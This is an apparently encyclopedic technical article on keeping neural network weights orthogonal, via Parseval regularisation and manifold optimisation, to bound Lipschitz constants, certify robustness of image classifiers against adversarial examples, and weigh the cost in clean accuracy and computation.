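# Parseval regularisation and optimisation on the orthogonal manifold: limiting weight norms, and the cost in clean accuracy

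## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and orthogonal weights

Parseval regularisation and optimisation on the orthogonal manifold are two ways to keep a neural network's weight matrices orthogonal, or close to it, during training. Most layers of a neural network multiply their input by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so such a layer does not enlarge a small change in its input. Parseval regularisation, which Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues introduced in *Parseval Networks* (2017), pulls the weights towards orthogonality during otherwise ordinary training. Manifold optimisation changes the training step so that the weights always remain orthogonal. People use both methods to stabilise the training of deep networks and to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, though the second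 use has often reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. A common illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda that a classifier labels correctly until an unnoticeable change makes it give another answer. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. AlexNet classified the altered versions of several unrelated pictures as ostriches.

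Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs changes by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. In a photograph n can exceed a hundred thousand, so the sum can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

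The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing each value by 8 brightness levels out of 255 gives an l∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an l2 size of about 1.74. Results in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. Nearly everything below about orthogonal weights concerns l2.

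Two attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, and after each one brings the input back within the permitted distance of the original. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by perturbing the inputs at every training step to raise the loss, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs.

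Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supplied the numbers that later work on defences started from. An ordinarily trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide network against PGD with an l∞ size of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, where ordinary training had reached 95.2%, and it kept 56.1% under FGSM of that size but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The ten points between the two attacks are a good reason to distrust any defence that reports FGSM alone. Adversarial training has improved a great deal since: Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a model whose training data included 300 million generated images. (The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed battery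 of strong attacks.)

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack of a given type and size. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share it classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a given radius changes the answer.

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, PGD fails to break 65 of those, and 50 are certified. The model's true robustness lies between 50 and 65, because PGD failed on 15 images that no proof covers. A stronger attack might lower the 65, and a sharper proof might raise the 50. Robustness figures measured by attacks have fallen repeatedly as researchers broke published defences with better attacks, and this history is the main argument for certificates. As Brau and colleagues point out, a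 certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, which is why CRA counts only correct predictions.

### Lipschitz constants and the product bound

Proving that no small perturbation changes the answer requires a limit on how far the output can move. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, with ‖·‖ standing for l2 length. It is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. A 1-Lipschitz network, one with L at most 1, never enlarges a change.

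If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, its Lipschitz constant L equals the spectral norm of W, which is the largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its input along certain perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) doubles any change along the first axis and halves any change along the second, so its singular values are 2 and 0.5 and its spectral norm is 2.

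Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are also linear maps, but their spectral norm is that of the whole operation on the image. This can exceed the spectral norm of the filter weights laid out as a matrix. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) showed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that, for a 3 × 3 filter, it is at most 3 times as large. This gap causes much of the trouble with convolutional networks discussed later.

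Activation functions sit between the weight matrices. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Some others have slightly larger constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives about 1.13 for GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so the bound for ten GELUs in a row is about 3.4. Standard attention layers, the core of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

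The constants of successive layers multiply. If g follows f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖,

and the same step repeated through the network shows that its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. With 1-Lipschitz activations, that is the product of the spectral norms. Where two branches meet in a sum, their constants add. A residual block, which outputs x + φ(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ, so even a 1-Lipschitz φ permits a doubling.

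Szegedy and colleagues had already computed Lipschitz constants for the layers of AlexNet in 2013. They got 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product, roughly 790,000, is an upper bound on the network's constant, and the true value may be far lower. They noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training but did not pursue the idea.

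### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin M is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation with an l2 length below

r = M / (L · √2)

can change a correct answer. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this in 2018. The square root of 2 comes from the two scores moving at once. A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most L·ε. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to split it equally, so that the correct score falls by L·ε/√2 while its rival rises by the same amount. The gap then closes by √2·L·ε, and the answer can flip only once that exceeds M.

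With M = 0.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.3/1.414, or about 0.21. On a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, that covers a change of nearly one brightness level out of 255 in every value at once, or a change of 54 levels in a single value. If the network instead has ten layers of spectral norm 1.5, the product bound allows L to be as large as 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and the same margin gives a radius of about 0.0037. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, so the certificate covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

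The example holds the margin fixed, which slightly favours the 1-Lipschitz network, because networks with large Lipschitz constants tend to have large margins. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both M and L ten times larger but leaves r unchanged, so robustness depends on the ratio of M to L. Brau and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, had a margin of 10.2, which vanished within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. One image is little evidence about averages, but it shows why a large margin doesn't indicate robustness unless L is also known.

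Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, since the output gives the margin and L needs computing only once. However, the certificate is only as good as the value of L used. Power iteration, the usual quick way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which flaws in a certifier's reference code let it certify 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples inside that radius.

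### What orthogonality adds

Making every weight tiny would satisfy a limit on L. The network would be very stable, but it would give almost the same scores to every input, so it would be useless as a classifier. A spectral norm of exactly 1 in every layer is a better target, though it constrains only the largest singular value.

The matrices A, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and Q, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both have spectral norm 1. A maps the input change (3, 4), which has length 5, to (3, 2), which has length about 3.6. Q maps it to (−1.4, 4.8), which still has length 5. The singular values of A are 1 and 0.5, so A never lengthens a vector but shrinks any component along its second axis. Both singular values of Q are 1. Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a square matrix whose transpose is its inverse. Since QᵀQ = I, ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖² for every x, so Q preserves the length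 of every vector.

After ten layers like A, a difference along the second axis has shrunk to a thousandth of its size. If the network used that difference to tell cats from dogs, the margin has shrunk with it, and the certificate still divides by L = 1, the limit the layers were allowed but did not reach. Training suffers too, because the gradient, which determines how each weight is updated, passes backwards through the same matrices. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) notes that a layer with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can shorten the gradient or preserve its length, but cannot lengthen it. Over many layers the gradient fades, and the network ends up with a much gentler slope than its constraint permits. A layer that passes every gradient back at full length has the property of gradient norm preservation. Orthogonal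 matrices have this property, but ReLU lacks it because it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. Li and colleagues therefore paired orthogonal weights with GroupSort, an activation that only reorders values, by sorting them within small groups.

Limiting each row of a matrix to length 1 does not limit the matrix's spectral norm to 1. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) has two rows of length 1, yet it sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Cisse and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that row lengths do not control the spectral norm unless the rows are orthogonal.

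Most weight matrices are not square. For a matrix W with at least as many columns as rows, the counterpart of orthogonality is that the rows are orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and each of length 1), so WWᵀ = I. Cisse and colleagues call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame, hence the name of their networks. It never lengthens a vector, but if it has more columns than rows, it sends some nonzero vectors to zero. For example, the single row (0.6, 0.8) sends the vector (0.6, 0.8) to 1 and the vector (0.8, −0.6) to 0. In the backward pass, Wᵀ preserves the length of every gradient. A matrix with more rows than columns can have orthonormal columns instead, WᵀW = I, and then it preserves the length of every input.

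The orthogonal matrices of a given size form the orthogonal manifold, and its rectangular counterpart is the Stiefel manifold. Both are curved. For instance, the 2 × 2 rotation matrices form a circle, with one point for each angle, and a straight step from a point on a circle leaves the circle. An ordinary training step is straight, so it generally destroys orthogonality.

Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint. The first approach adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights drift away from orthogonality. This is a soft constraint, which keeps the weights only near orthogonality. Parseval networks take this approach, although in practice they apply the penalty as a small extra update after each training step. The second approach is a parameterisation, which passes unconstrained learned numbers through a formula whose output is always orthogonal,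 or at least has spectral norm no more than 1. The third uses an optimiser that moves along the manifold with a retraction, a map that turns a step in a tangent direction into a point on the manifold. An exact parameterisation or a manifold optimiser imposes a hard constraint, which holds at every step up to rounding error.

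## Optimisation on the orthogonal manifold, up to 2017

Researchers first wanted orthogonal weights to make deep networks trainable, and only later to make them robust to attacks. In a network of a hundred layers, or one that applies the same layer a thousand times, even slight stretching or shrinking of signals and gradients compounds until training stalls or diverges. Researchers devised methods to prevent this, including optimisation on the orthogonal manifold, and their experiments gave early evidence of the drawbacks of strict orthogonality.

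### Orthogonal weights for stable signals

A common way to initialise an N × N weight matrix is to draw each entry independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√N, which on average preserves the length of a vector. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that preserving length on average is not enough. A layer that stretches one direction by 1.2 and shrinks another by 0.75 also keeps the average squared length at about 1, but if ten such layers line up, the first direction grows sixfold and the second shrinks to about an eighteenth. When Saxe and colleagues multiplied many random Gaussian matrices together, most singular values of the product became vanishingly small, while a few became very large. Random orthogonal matrices don't have this problem, because their product is also orthogonal, so its singular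 values all equal 1 at any depth.

They trained linear networks, which have no activation functions, on MNIST with either Gaussian or orthogonal starting weights, at depths up to about a hundred layers. For each depth they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that trained fastest. Training time grew with depth for Gaussian weights but stayed about the same at any large depth for orthogonal weights. The difference was modest at around six layers, a common depth in applications at the time. With tanh, an activation that squashes large values, orthogonal weights kept signals stable through 100 layers only if a scaling factor on the weights was close to 1. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) later proved that deep linear networks converge faster from orthogonal starting weights than from Gaussian ones.

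Stability matters even more in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and multiply their hidden state, the vector that serves as their memory, by the same matrix at every step. Over 1,000 steps, a direction that grows by 1% per step grows about 21,000-fold, and one that shrinks by 1% per step falls to about 1/23,000 of its size. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore made the recurrent matrix unitary, the equivalent of orthogonal for complex numbers. They proved that with such a matrix and ReLU-like activations the gradient cannot grow as it passes back through time, though it can still shrink.

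Projecting an n × n matrix back onto the unitary matrices after every training step would take on the order of n³ operations each time. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided the projection by building the matrix as a product of simple unitary pieces: diagonal matrices, reflections, a fixed reordering and Fourier transforms. The product stays unitary whatever values its parameters take, and multiplying a vector by it takes only about n log n operations.

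They compared the unitary network with an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps. In the copying task, the network reads ten symbols, waits, and must then reproduce them. The unitary network solved it for waits of up to 500 steps, while the LSTM did no better than guessing without memory for any wait longer than 100 steps. On MNIST digits read one pixel at a time, the LSTM got 98.2% right and the unitary network 95.1%. After a fixed random shuffle of the pixels, which spreads related pixels far apart in the sequence, the unitary network got 91.4% right and the LSTM 88%, although the unitary network had less than a quarter as many parameters.

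### Strict and relaxed orthogonality in recurrent networks

Products of simple pieces reach only some of the unitary matrices, so other researchers optimised the full matrix directly on the manifold. Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, asked whether the constraint itself does harm. They wrote the recurrent matrix as W = USVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and S a diagonal matrix of singular values, and updated U and V with steps along the manifold. Each singular value came from an unconstrained number p through

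s = 1 + 2m(σ(p) − 0.5),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every singular value therefore stays between 1 − m and 1 + m. Setting the margin m to 0 makes W exactly orthogonal, and raising it relaxes the constraint by a known amount. (This margin has nothing to do with the margin between a classifier's scores.)

On the copying task, wider margins made training faster for delays of 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. At 10,000 steps, a margin of 0.001 worked best, and a network with no limit on its singular values failed altogether. The table gives the share of MNIST test digits that networks with 128 hidden units classified correctly when given one pixel at a time.

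| Singular values of the recurrent matrix | Pixels in order (%) | Pixels shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 77.18 | 83.56 |
| 0.999 to 1.001 | 79.26 | 84.59 |
| 0.99 to 1.01 | 85.47 | 89.63 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 94.10 | 91.44 |
| 0 to 2 | 93.84 | 90.83 |
| No limit, orthogonal start | 93.24 | 90.51 |
| No limit, Gaussian start | 66.71 | 79.33 |
| LSTM | 97.30 | 92.62 |

Starting from an orthogonal matrix helped a great deal, but forcing the matrix to stay orthogonal lowered accuracy on the ordered digits by 17 points compared with allowing a margin of 0.1. On predicting the next character in sentences of up to 75 characters, the strictly orthogonal network scored 55.31%, against 57.38% for the network with no limit and an orthogonal start. When the data included sentences of up to 300 characters, the strict network did better, scoring 54.88% against 51.30%.

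Much of the accuracy loss on MNIST seems to come from the activation. These networks used tanh, which shrinks signals, and an exactly orthogonal matrix cannot compensate. In the relaxed networks, the singular values rose to an average of about 1.05. When Vorontsov and colleagues multiplied the signal by 1.05 before the tanh, the strictly orthogonal network nearly matched the best results. With an activation that preserves length, networks performed equally well at every margin, with over 90% accuracy on the shuffled digits. The GroupSort activation preserves length for the same reason.

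The low learning rate for U and V may also have caused some of the slowness. It was 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate for the other parameters, and at margin 0 the recurrent matrix could change only through U and V. However, the near-recovery with a gain of 1.05 suggests that the learning rate was not the main cause on MNIST.

### One step on the manifold

Let X be the current weight matrix, a point on the manifold, so XᵀX = I. Let G be the Euclidean gradient, the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Ordinary gradient descent replaces X with X − ηG, where η is the learning rate.

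If X is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, η = 0.1 and G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the ordinary step gives the matrix with rows (0.9, −0.2) and (0, 0.9). Its singular values are about 1.006 and 0.806, so after one step the layer already shrinks one direction by nearly a fifth.

The manifold method first removes the part of G that would break orthogonality. Suppose X moves a tiny distance in the direction Z. The product XᵀX then changes by XᵀZ + ZᵀX, up to terms too small to matter, so X stays orthogonal to first order only if

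XᵀZ + ZᵀX = 0.

The matrices Z that satisfy this equation form the tangent space at X. On a circle, the tangent space at a point is the straight line that touches the circle there. At X = I the equation becomes Z = −Zᵀ. Its 2 × 2 solutions have rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and they are the directions of pure rotation.

The Riemannian gradient is the part of G that lies in the tangent space:

Z = G − X sym(XᵀG), where sym(A) = (A + Aᵀ)/2.

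In the example, XᵀG equals G, and sym(G) has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting sym(G) from G leaves Z with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a pure rotation. The subtracted part would have stretched or shrunk the layer.

In this example, the projection reduces the immediate improvement in the loss by two thirds, because most of the gradient here corresponds to a change of scale. For a small step, the loss falls by about η times the sum of the products of matching entries in G and the direction of travel. This is 0.1 × (1 + 4 + 0 + 1) = 0.6 for the ordinary step and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the manifold step.

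Moving to X − ηZ gives the matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1). Both its singular values are about 1.005, so the error falls from nearly 20% to half a percent. A retraction removes the remaining error, which comes from taking a straight step on a curved manifold. Here it gives a rotation by exactly or almost exactly 0.1 radian, with both singular values equal to 1.

### Four retractions and their costs

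The exponential map follows the manifold exactly, moving along a geodesic, the curved counterpart of a straight line, for the length of the step. *The Geometry of Algorithms with Orthogonality Constraints* gives the classic account of geodesics on the Stiefel manifold. For a square X the map is X·exp(−ηXᵀZ), where exp is the matrix exponential, an infinite series of matrix powers. For an n × k matrix, most of the computation is a QR decomposition of an n × k matrix and the exponential of a 2k × 2k matrix, according to *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (2019).

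The other common retractions approximate the geodesic but still land exactly on the manifold. The Cayley transform replaces the exponential with a fraction. With A = ZXᵀ for a square X, the new matrix is

(I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)X.

The polar factor Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2) is the orthogonal matrix closest to Y = X − ηZ. The QR retraction factorises Y into a matrix Q with orthonormal columns and an upper triangular matrix R, then keeps Q. The diagonal of R must be positive, because otherwise some columns of Q can have their signs reversed, which makes the weights jump.

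| Retraction | Rotation in the example (radians) | Main cost for n rows and p columns |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.1000 | QR decomposition and a 2p × 2p matrix exponential |
| Cayley | 0.0999 | Solving an n × n linear system, in the form above |
| Polar factor | 0.0997 | Eigenvalue decomposition of a p × p matrix |
| QR | 0.0997 | About 2p²(n − p/3) operations |

The four methods are nearly interchangeable at a small step, so the choice between them depends on how much computation they need. Harandi and Fernando (2016), in *Generalized BackPropagation, Étude De Cas*, recommended QR because it needs less computation than the Cayley transform. How lengths are measured on the manifold matters more to anyone copying a learning rate. Vorontsov and colleagues used the Cayley update with A = GXᵀ − XGᵀ, which is twice as large in the example, so the same η of 0.1 turns the matrix by about 0.2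 radian.

Momentum also needs adjusting. It smooths training steps by adding up recent gradients, but gradients from different points on a manifold belong to different tangent spaces, and their sum may not be tangent at any point. An exact method would transport each old direction along the manifold. Harandi and Fernando used less computation by accumulating ordinary gradients as usual and projecting the total onto the tangent space at the current weights.

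### The first orthogonal layers in image networks

Harandi and Fernando applied the QR step to fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and called the result a Stiefel layer. They replaced the final layer of LeNet, a small image classifier, with a Stiefel layer and left its convolutions unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.7% to 54.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On STL, which has far fewer training images, it rose from 51.4% to 62.1%.

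They argued that the gain on STL was large because the constraint narrows the search when data are scarce. An n × p matrix has np free parameters, and requiring orthonormal columns removes p(p + 1)/2 of them, so a 4096 × 1000 layer goes from about 4.1 million free parameters to 3.6 million.

They also inserted a 200-unit Stiefel layer into larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them to recognise types of bird, aircraft and car. The gains ranged from a tenth of a point to ten points. The modified networks had an extra narrow layer as well as the constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of orthogonality.

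A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each pair of input and output channels. In *Optimization on Submanifolds of Convolution Kernels in CNNs*, Ozay and Okatani (2016) constrained each kernel separately and showed that different ways of normalising a kernel place it on different manifolds. A kernel whose squared entries sum to 1 lies on a sphere, one with columns of length 1 lies on the oblique manifold, and one with orthonormal columns lies on the Stiefel manifold. Steps on matrices as small as 3 × 3 take little computation. However, orthogonal kernels do not make the whole layer orthogonal, because each output adds up the results from many input channels, and the sum can be much larger than the input.

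In *Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding*, Jia (2016) instead treated each layer as a single matrix and gave up exact orthogonality. Jia started from orthogonal weights, trained with ordinary gradient descent, and computed every layer's singular values once per pass through the data. Jia then lowered any value above 1 + ε to 1 + ε and raised any value below 1/(1 + ε) to 1/(1 + ε). On CIFAR-10, this required one decomposition per layer every 391 training steps, which added negligible time. Without the clipping, the singular values spread widely during training even though they had all started at 1.

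Jia's methods raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.79% to 91.97% for a plain 20-layer network, and from 87.92% to 90.10% for a 38-layer one. For a 68-layer residual network, the average over five runs rose from 93.78% to 94.21%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs, a large network's top answer was right 78.80% of the time with the methods and 78.39% without. Jia called the ImageNet gain smaller than expected.

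Jia's best results used ε = 0.5, which lets singular values range from about 0.67 to 1.5. That range is narrow enough to stabilise training but far too wide for a useful robustness certificate, as the earlier example of ten layers at 1.5 showed. Jia also noticed that batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each output of a layer by its own learned factor, can undo the orthogonality of the weights. If the weight matrix has orthonormal rows, the singular values of the rescaled layer are exactly the sizes of those factors. Jia therefore bounded the factors as well, which raised the 68-layer network's average accuracy to 94.51%.

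### Orthogonal weight normalisation

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Orthogonal Weight Normalization*, set out to make every layer of a feed-forward network orthogonal, including its convolutions. They first tested the manifold steps on MNIST using networks with four hidden layers of 100 units, QR and Cayley retractions, and learning rates from 0.0005 to 5. Training became unstable or diverged at learning rates above 0.05, while at smaller ones it was stable but slower than unconstrained training and ended with a worse loss. Taking an ordinary step and then projecting back with QR was stable but also ended with a higher training loss than unconstrained training.

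This conflicts with a small test by Harandi and Fernando, in which manifold steps beat projection at finding the main directions of variation in a dataset. Their test constrained only one matrix. Huang and colleagues argued that depth makes the problem harder, because each layer's manifold problem depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

Their alternative is a parameterisation. The network stores an unconstrained matrix V, with one row per filter, and computes the weights from it at every training step:

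1. Subtract from each row of V its own average.
2. Compute Σ = VVᵀ and decompose it as Σ = DΛDᵀ, where Λ holds the eigenvalues and D the eigenvectors.
3. Set W = DΛ^(−1/2)DᵀV and use W as the layer's weights.
4. Pass the gradient back through these formulas and update V with an ordinary optimiser.

The formula in step 3 gives WWᵀ = I, and of all matrices with orthonormal rows, W is the closest to the centred V. W is again the polar factor, but it is now computed inside the network instead of after the update. This closeness turned out to be essential, as training failed to converge with the simpler formula Λ^(−1/2)DᵀV, which also produces orthonormal rows.

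Each convolutional filter is flattened into a row, so a 3 × 3 filter over 512 input channels becomes a row of 4,608 numbers. Decomposing Σ takes on the order of n³ operations for n filters, so Huang and colleagues split the filters into groups of 64 and made each group orthogonal separately. For 512 filters, this reduces the operation count from about 134 million (512³) to about 2.1 million (8 × 64³), a factor of 64. Grouping also makes the method usable in layers with more filters than each filter has entries, where the rows cannot all be perpendicular.

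Smaller groups constrain the network less, and on a face-recognition task the largest groups, with 128 filters, did worse than smaller ones. When each filter also had a learned scale, the largest groups did better than smaller ones and gave the best result. This fits the finding from recurrent networks that preserving length exactly can be too strict.

The table gives clean accuracy with ordinary weights and with orthogonal weight normalisation. For ImageNet the figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

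| Dataset and network | Ordinary (%) | Orthogonal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-style | 89.61 | 91.39 |
| CIFAR-10, BN-Inception | 94.62 | 95.26 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 96.11 | 96.27 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-style | 63.98 | 67.42 |
| CIFAR-100, BN-Inception | 75.13 | 77.98 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 81.15 | 81.24 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 79.09 | 79.57 |
| ImageNet, BN-Inception | 87.50 | 90.17 |
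| ImageNet, 34-layer ResNet | 90.16 | 90.32 |
| ImageNet, 34-layer Pre-ResNet | 90.21 | 90.55 |

Gains were large for plain VGG-style networks and small for residual networks. The headline result was a cut in CIFAR-100 error from 20.04% to 18.61% on a wide residual network. The 20.04% was the originally published baseline, and the network's developers had since reported 18.85%. The 18.61% came from a version with only the first layer orthogonal. Making every convolution orthogonal gave 18.76%, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across five runs, which is indistinguishable from the updated baseline. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues also constrained only the first layer of the two residual networks.

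These weights do not make a network 1-Lipschitz either, because a filter in one group can duplicate a filter in another. The flattened filter matrix of a layer with eight groups can therefore have a spectral norm as high as √8, or about 2.8, and the convolution it defines can have a higher norm still. Huang and colleagues mentioned adversarial robustness only as a possible future use.

### The cost of repeated decompositions

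Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and at each step a hard constraint needs at least one decomposition per layer, or something that takes as much computation. By the operation count above, a QR decomposition of a 4096 × 4096 fully connected layer takes about 92 billion operations. Passing one input through that layer takes about 34 million, so the retraction takes as many operations as passing 2,700 inputs through the layer, while a typical batch held 128.

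In theory, orthogonalisation adds relatively less computation to convolutional layers, because they reuse each filter at every position in the image. For 512 filters of size 3 × 3 over 512 channels, applied to an 8 × 8 grid, one QR decomposition takes about as much computation as running eight images through the layer. But such decompositions ran slowly on graphics processors. Even with groups of 64, a training step on the wide residual network took 3.12 seconds with orthogonal weight normalisation and 1.1 seconds without. Steps on the VGG-style network took 0.46 seconds with it and 0.26 without, but on CIFAR-100 the network needed only 17 epochs (passes through the training data) to match what ordinary training reached in 100.

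Researchers therefore looked for ways to reduce the computation per step. Jia decomposed matrices only rarely, and Huang and colleagues decomposed small blocks. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues avoided decompositions entirely by using a fast approximate update that needs only matrix multiplications. Manifold steps later returned at much larger scale in the LipNeXt image classifiers.

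## Parseval networks, 2017

Cisse and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, wanted image classifiers that resist attack, and to do this they needed to keep the weights nearly orthogonal without slowing training. They considered retractions such as the Cayley transform too computationally demanding for neural networks, so they made a small correction after every ordinary training step, using only matrix multiplication.

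### From the loss to the Lipschitz constant

Their argument concerns the loss, the number that training reduces. Let λ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores, and Λ that of the network. An attacker who moves an image by at most ε moves the scores by at most Λε, and so raises the loss by at most λΛε. Averaging over all images gives

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + λ · Λ · ε,

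where the adversarial loss is the average loss after the worst permitted perturbation of each image. For the log-loss, which most classifiers use, λ is at most √2 when ε is an l2 length.

The bound is a reason to keep Λ small, but it is loose. An l∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an l2 length of 1.74, so even with Λ = 1 the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.46. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a log-loss of 2.30, so the bound cannot rule out an attack of this size that leaves the network no better than guessing.

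Cisse and colleagues also expected a benefit on ordinary images. They cited a theorem that bounds the gap between a network's loss on its training images and its loss on new ones, and this bound also depends on Λ. Another term in the bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so the theorem gives only a weak reason to expect better clean accuracy.

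### The penalty and the update

Take a weight matrix W with no more rows than columns. Its rows are orthonormal when WWᵀ = I, and the penalty measures the distance from that state:

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WWᵀ − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries and β sets the strength. The gradient of R is 2β(WWᵀ − I)W. One gradient step of size ½ gives the Parseval update:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The preprint has WᵀW in the penalty where it should have WWᵀ, since WᵀW cannot equal the identity when W has more columns than rows. The error is harmless because the two penalties differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient.

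Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would keep the weights on the manifold. Cisse and colleagues decided against this because it takes too much computation and could also carry the weights far from where the training step had put them. Their algorithm takes only one step on the penalty each time:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss on a batch of images and take an ordinary training step.
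2. In each hidden layer, apply the Parseval update to W, or to a random selection of its rows.
3. Project the coefficients of the residual sums, described below, back onto their permitted range.

Updating only a random subset of the rows saves most of the computation in large fully connected layers. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the full update takes about 17 billion multiplications. With 30% of the rows, which worked well in the fully connected networks of Cisse and colleagues, it takes about 1.5 billion. However, each row then takes part in only 30% of the updates, and each pair of rows in about 9%, so the method corrects the angle between two rows about eleven times more slowly. Convolutional layers have much smaller matrices, and the full update added negligible time there.

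### How strong the pull is

The update leaves the singular vectors of W alone and changes each singular value s separately:

s ← (1 + β)s − βs³.

A value of 1 stays where it is, smaller values grow and larger ones shrink. A value of exactly 0 also stays put, so the update cannot revive a direction that a layer has lost completely. Writing s = 1 + d, where d is a small deviation, the rule becomes

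d ← (1 − 2β)d − 3βd² − βd³.

Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for their CIFAR networks. Each update removes only 0.06% of a singular value's small deviation from 1, so halving the deviation takes about 1,155 updates, or roughly three epochs with 50,000 training images in batches of 128.

With β = ½ the first term vanishes, and the new deviation is about −1.5d². A singular value of 1.1 goes to 0.9845 and then to 0.9996. This is no longer a gentle pull but a well-known way to compute an orthogonal matrix, which Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Their method approximates the polar factor, the closest matrix with orthonormal rows or columns, by repeating

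W ← W(I + ½Q + ⅜Q² + …), where Q = I − WᵀW.

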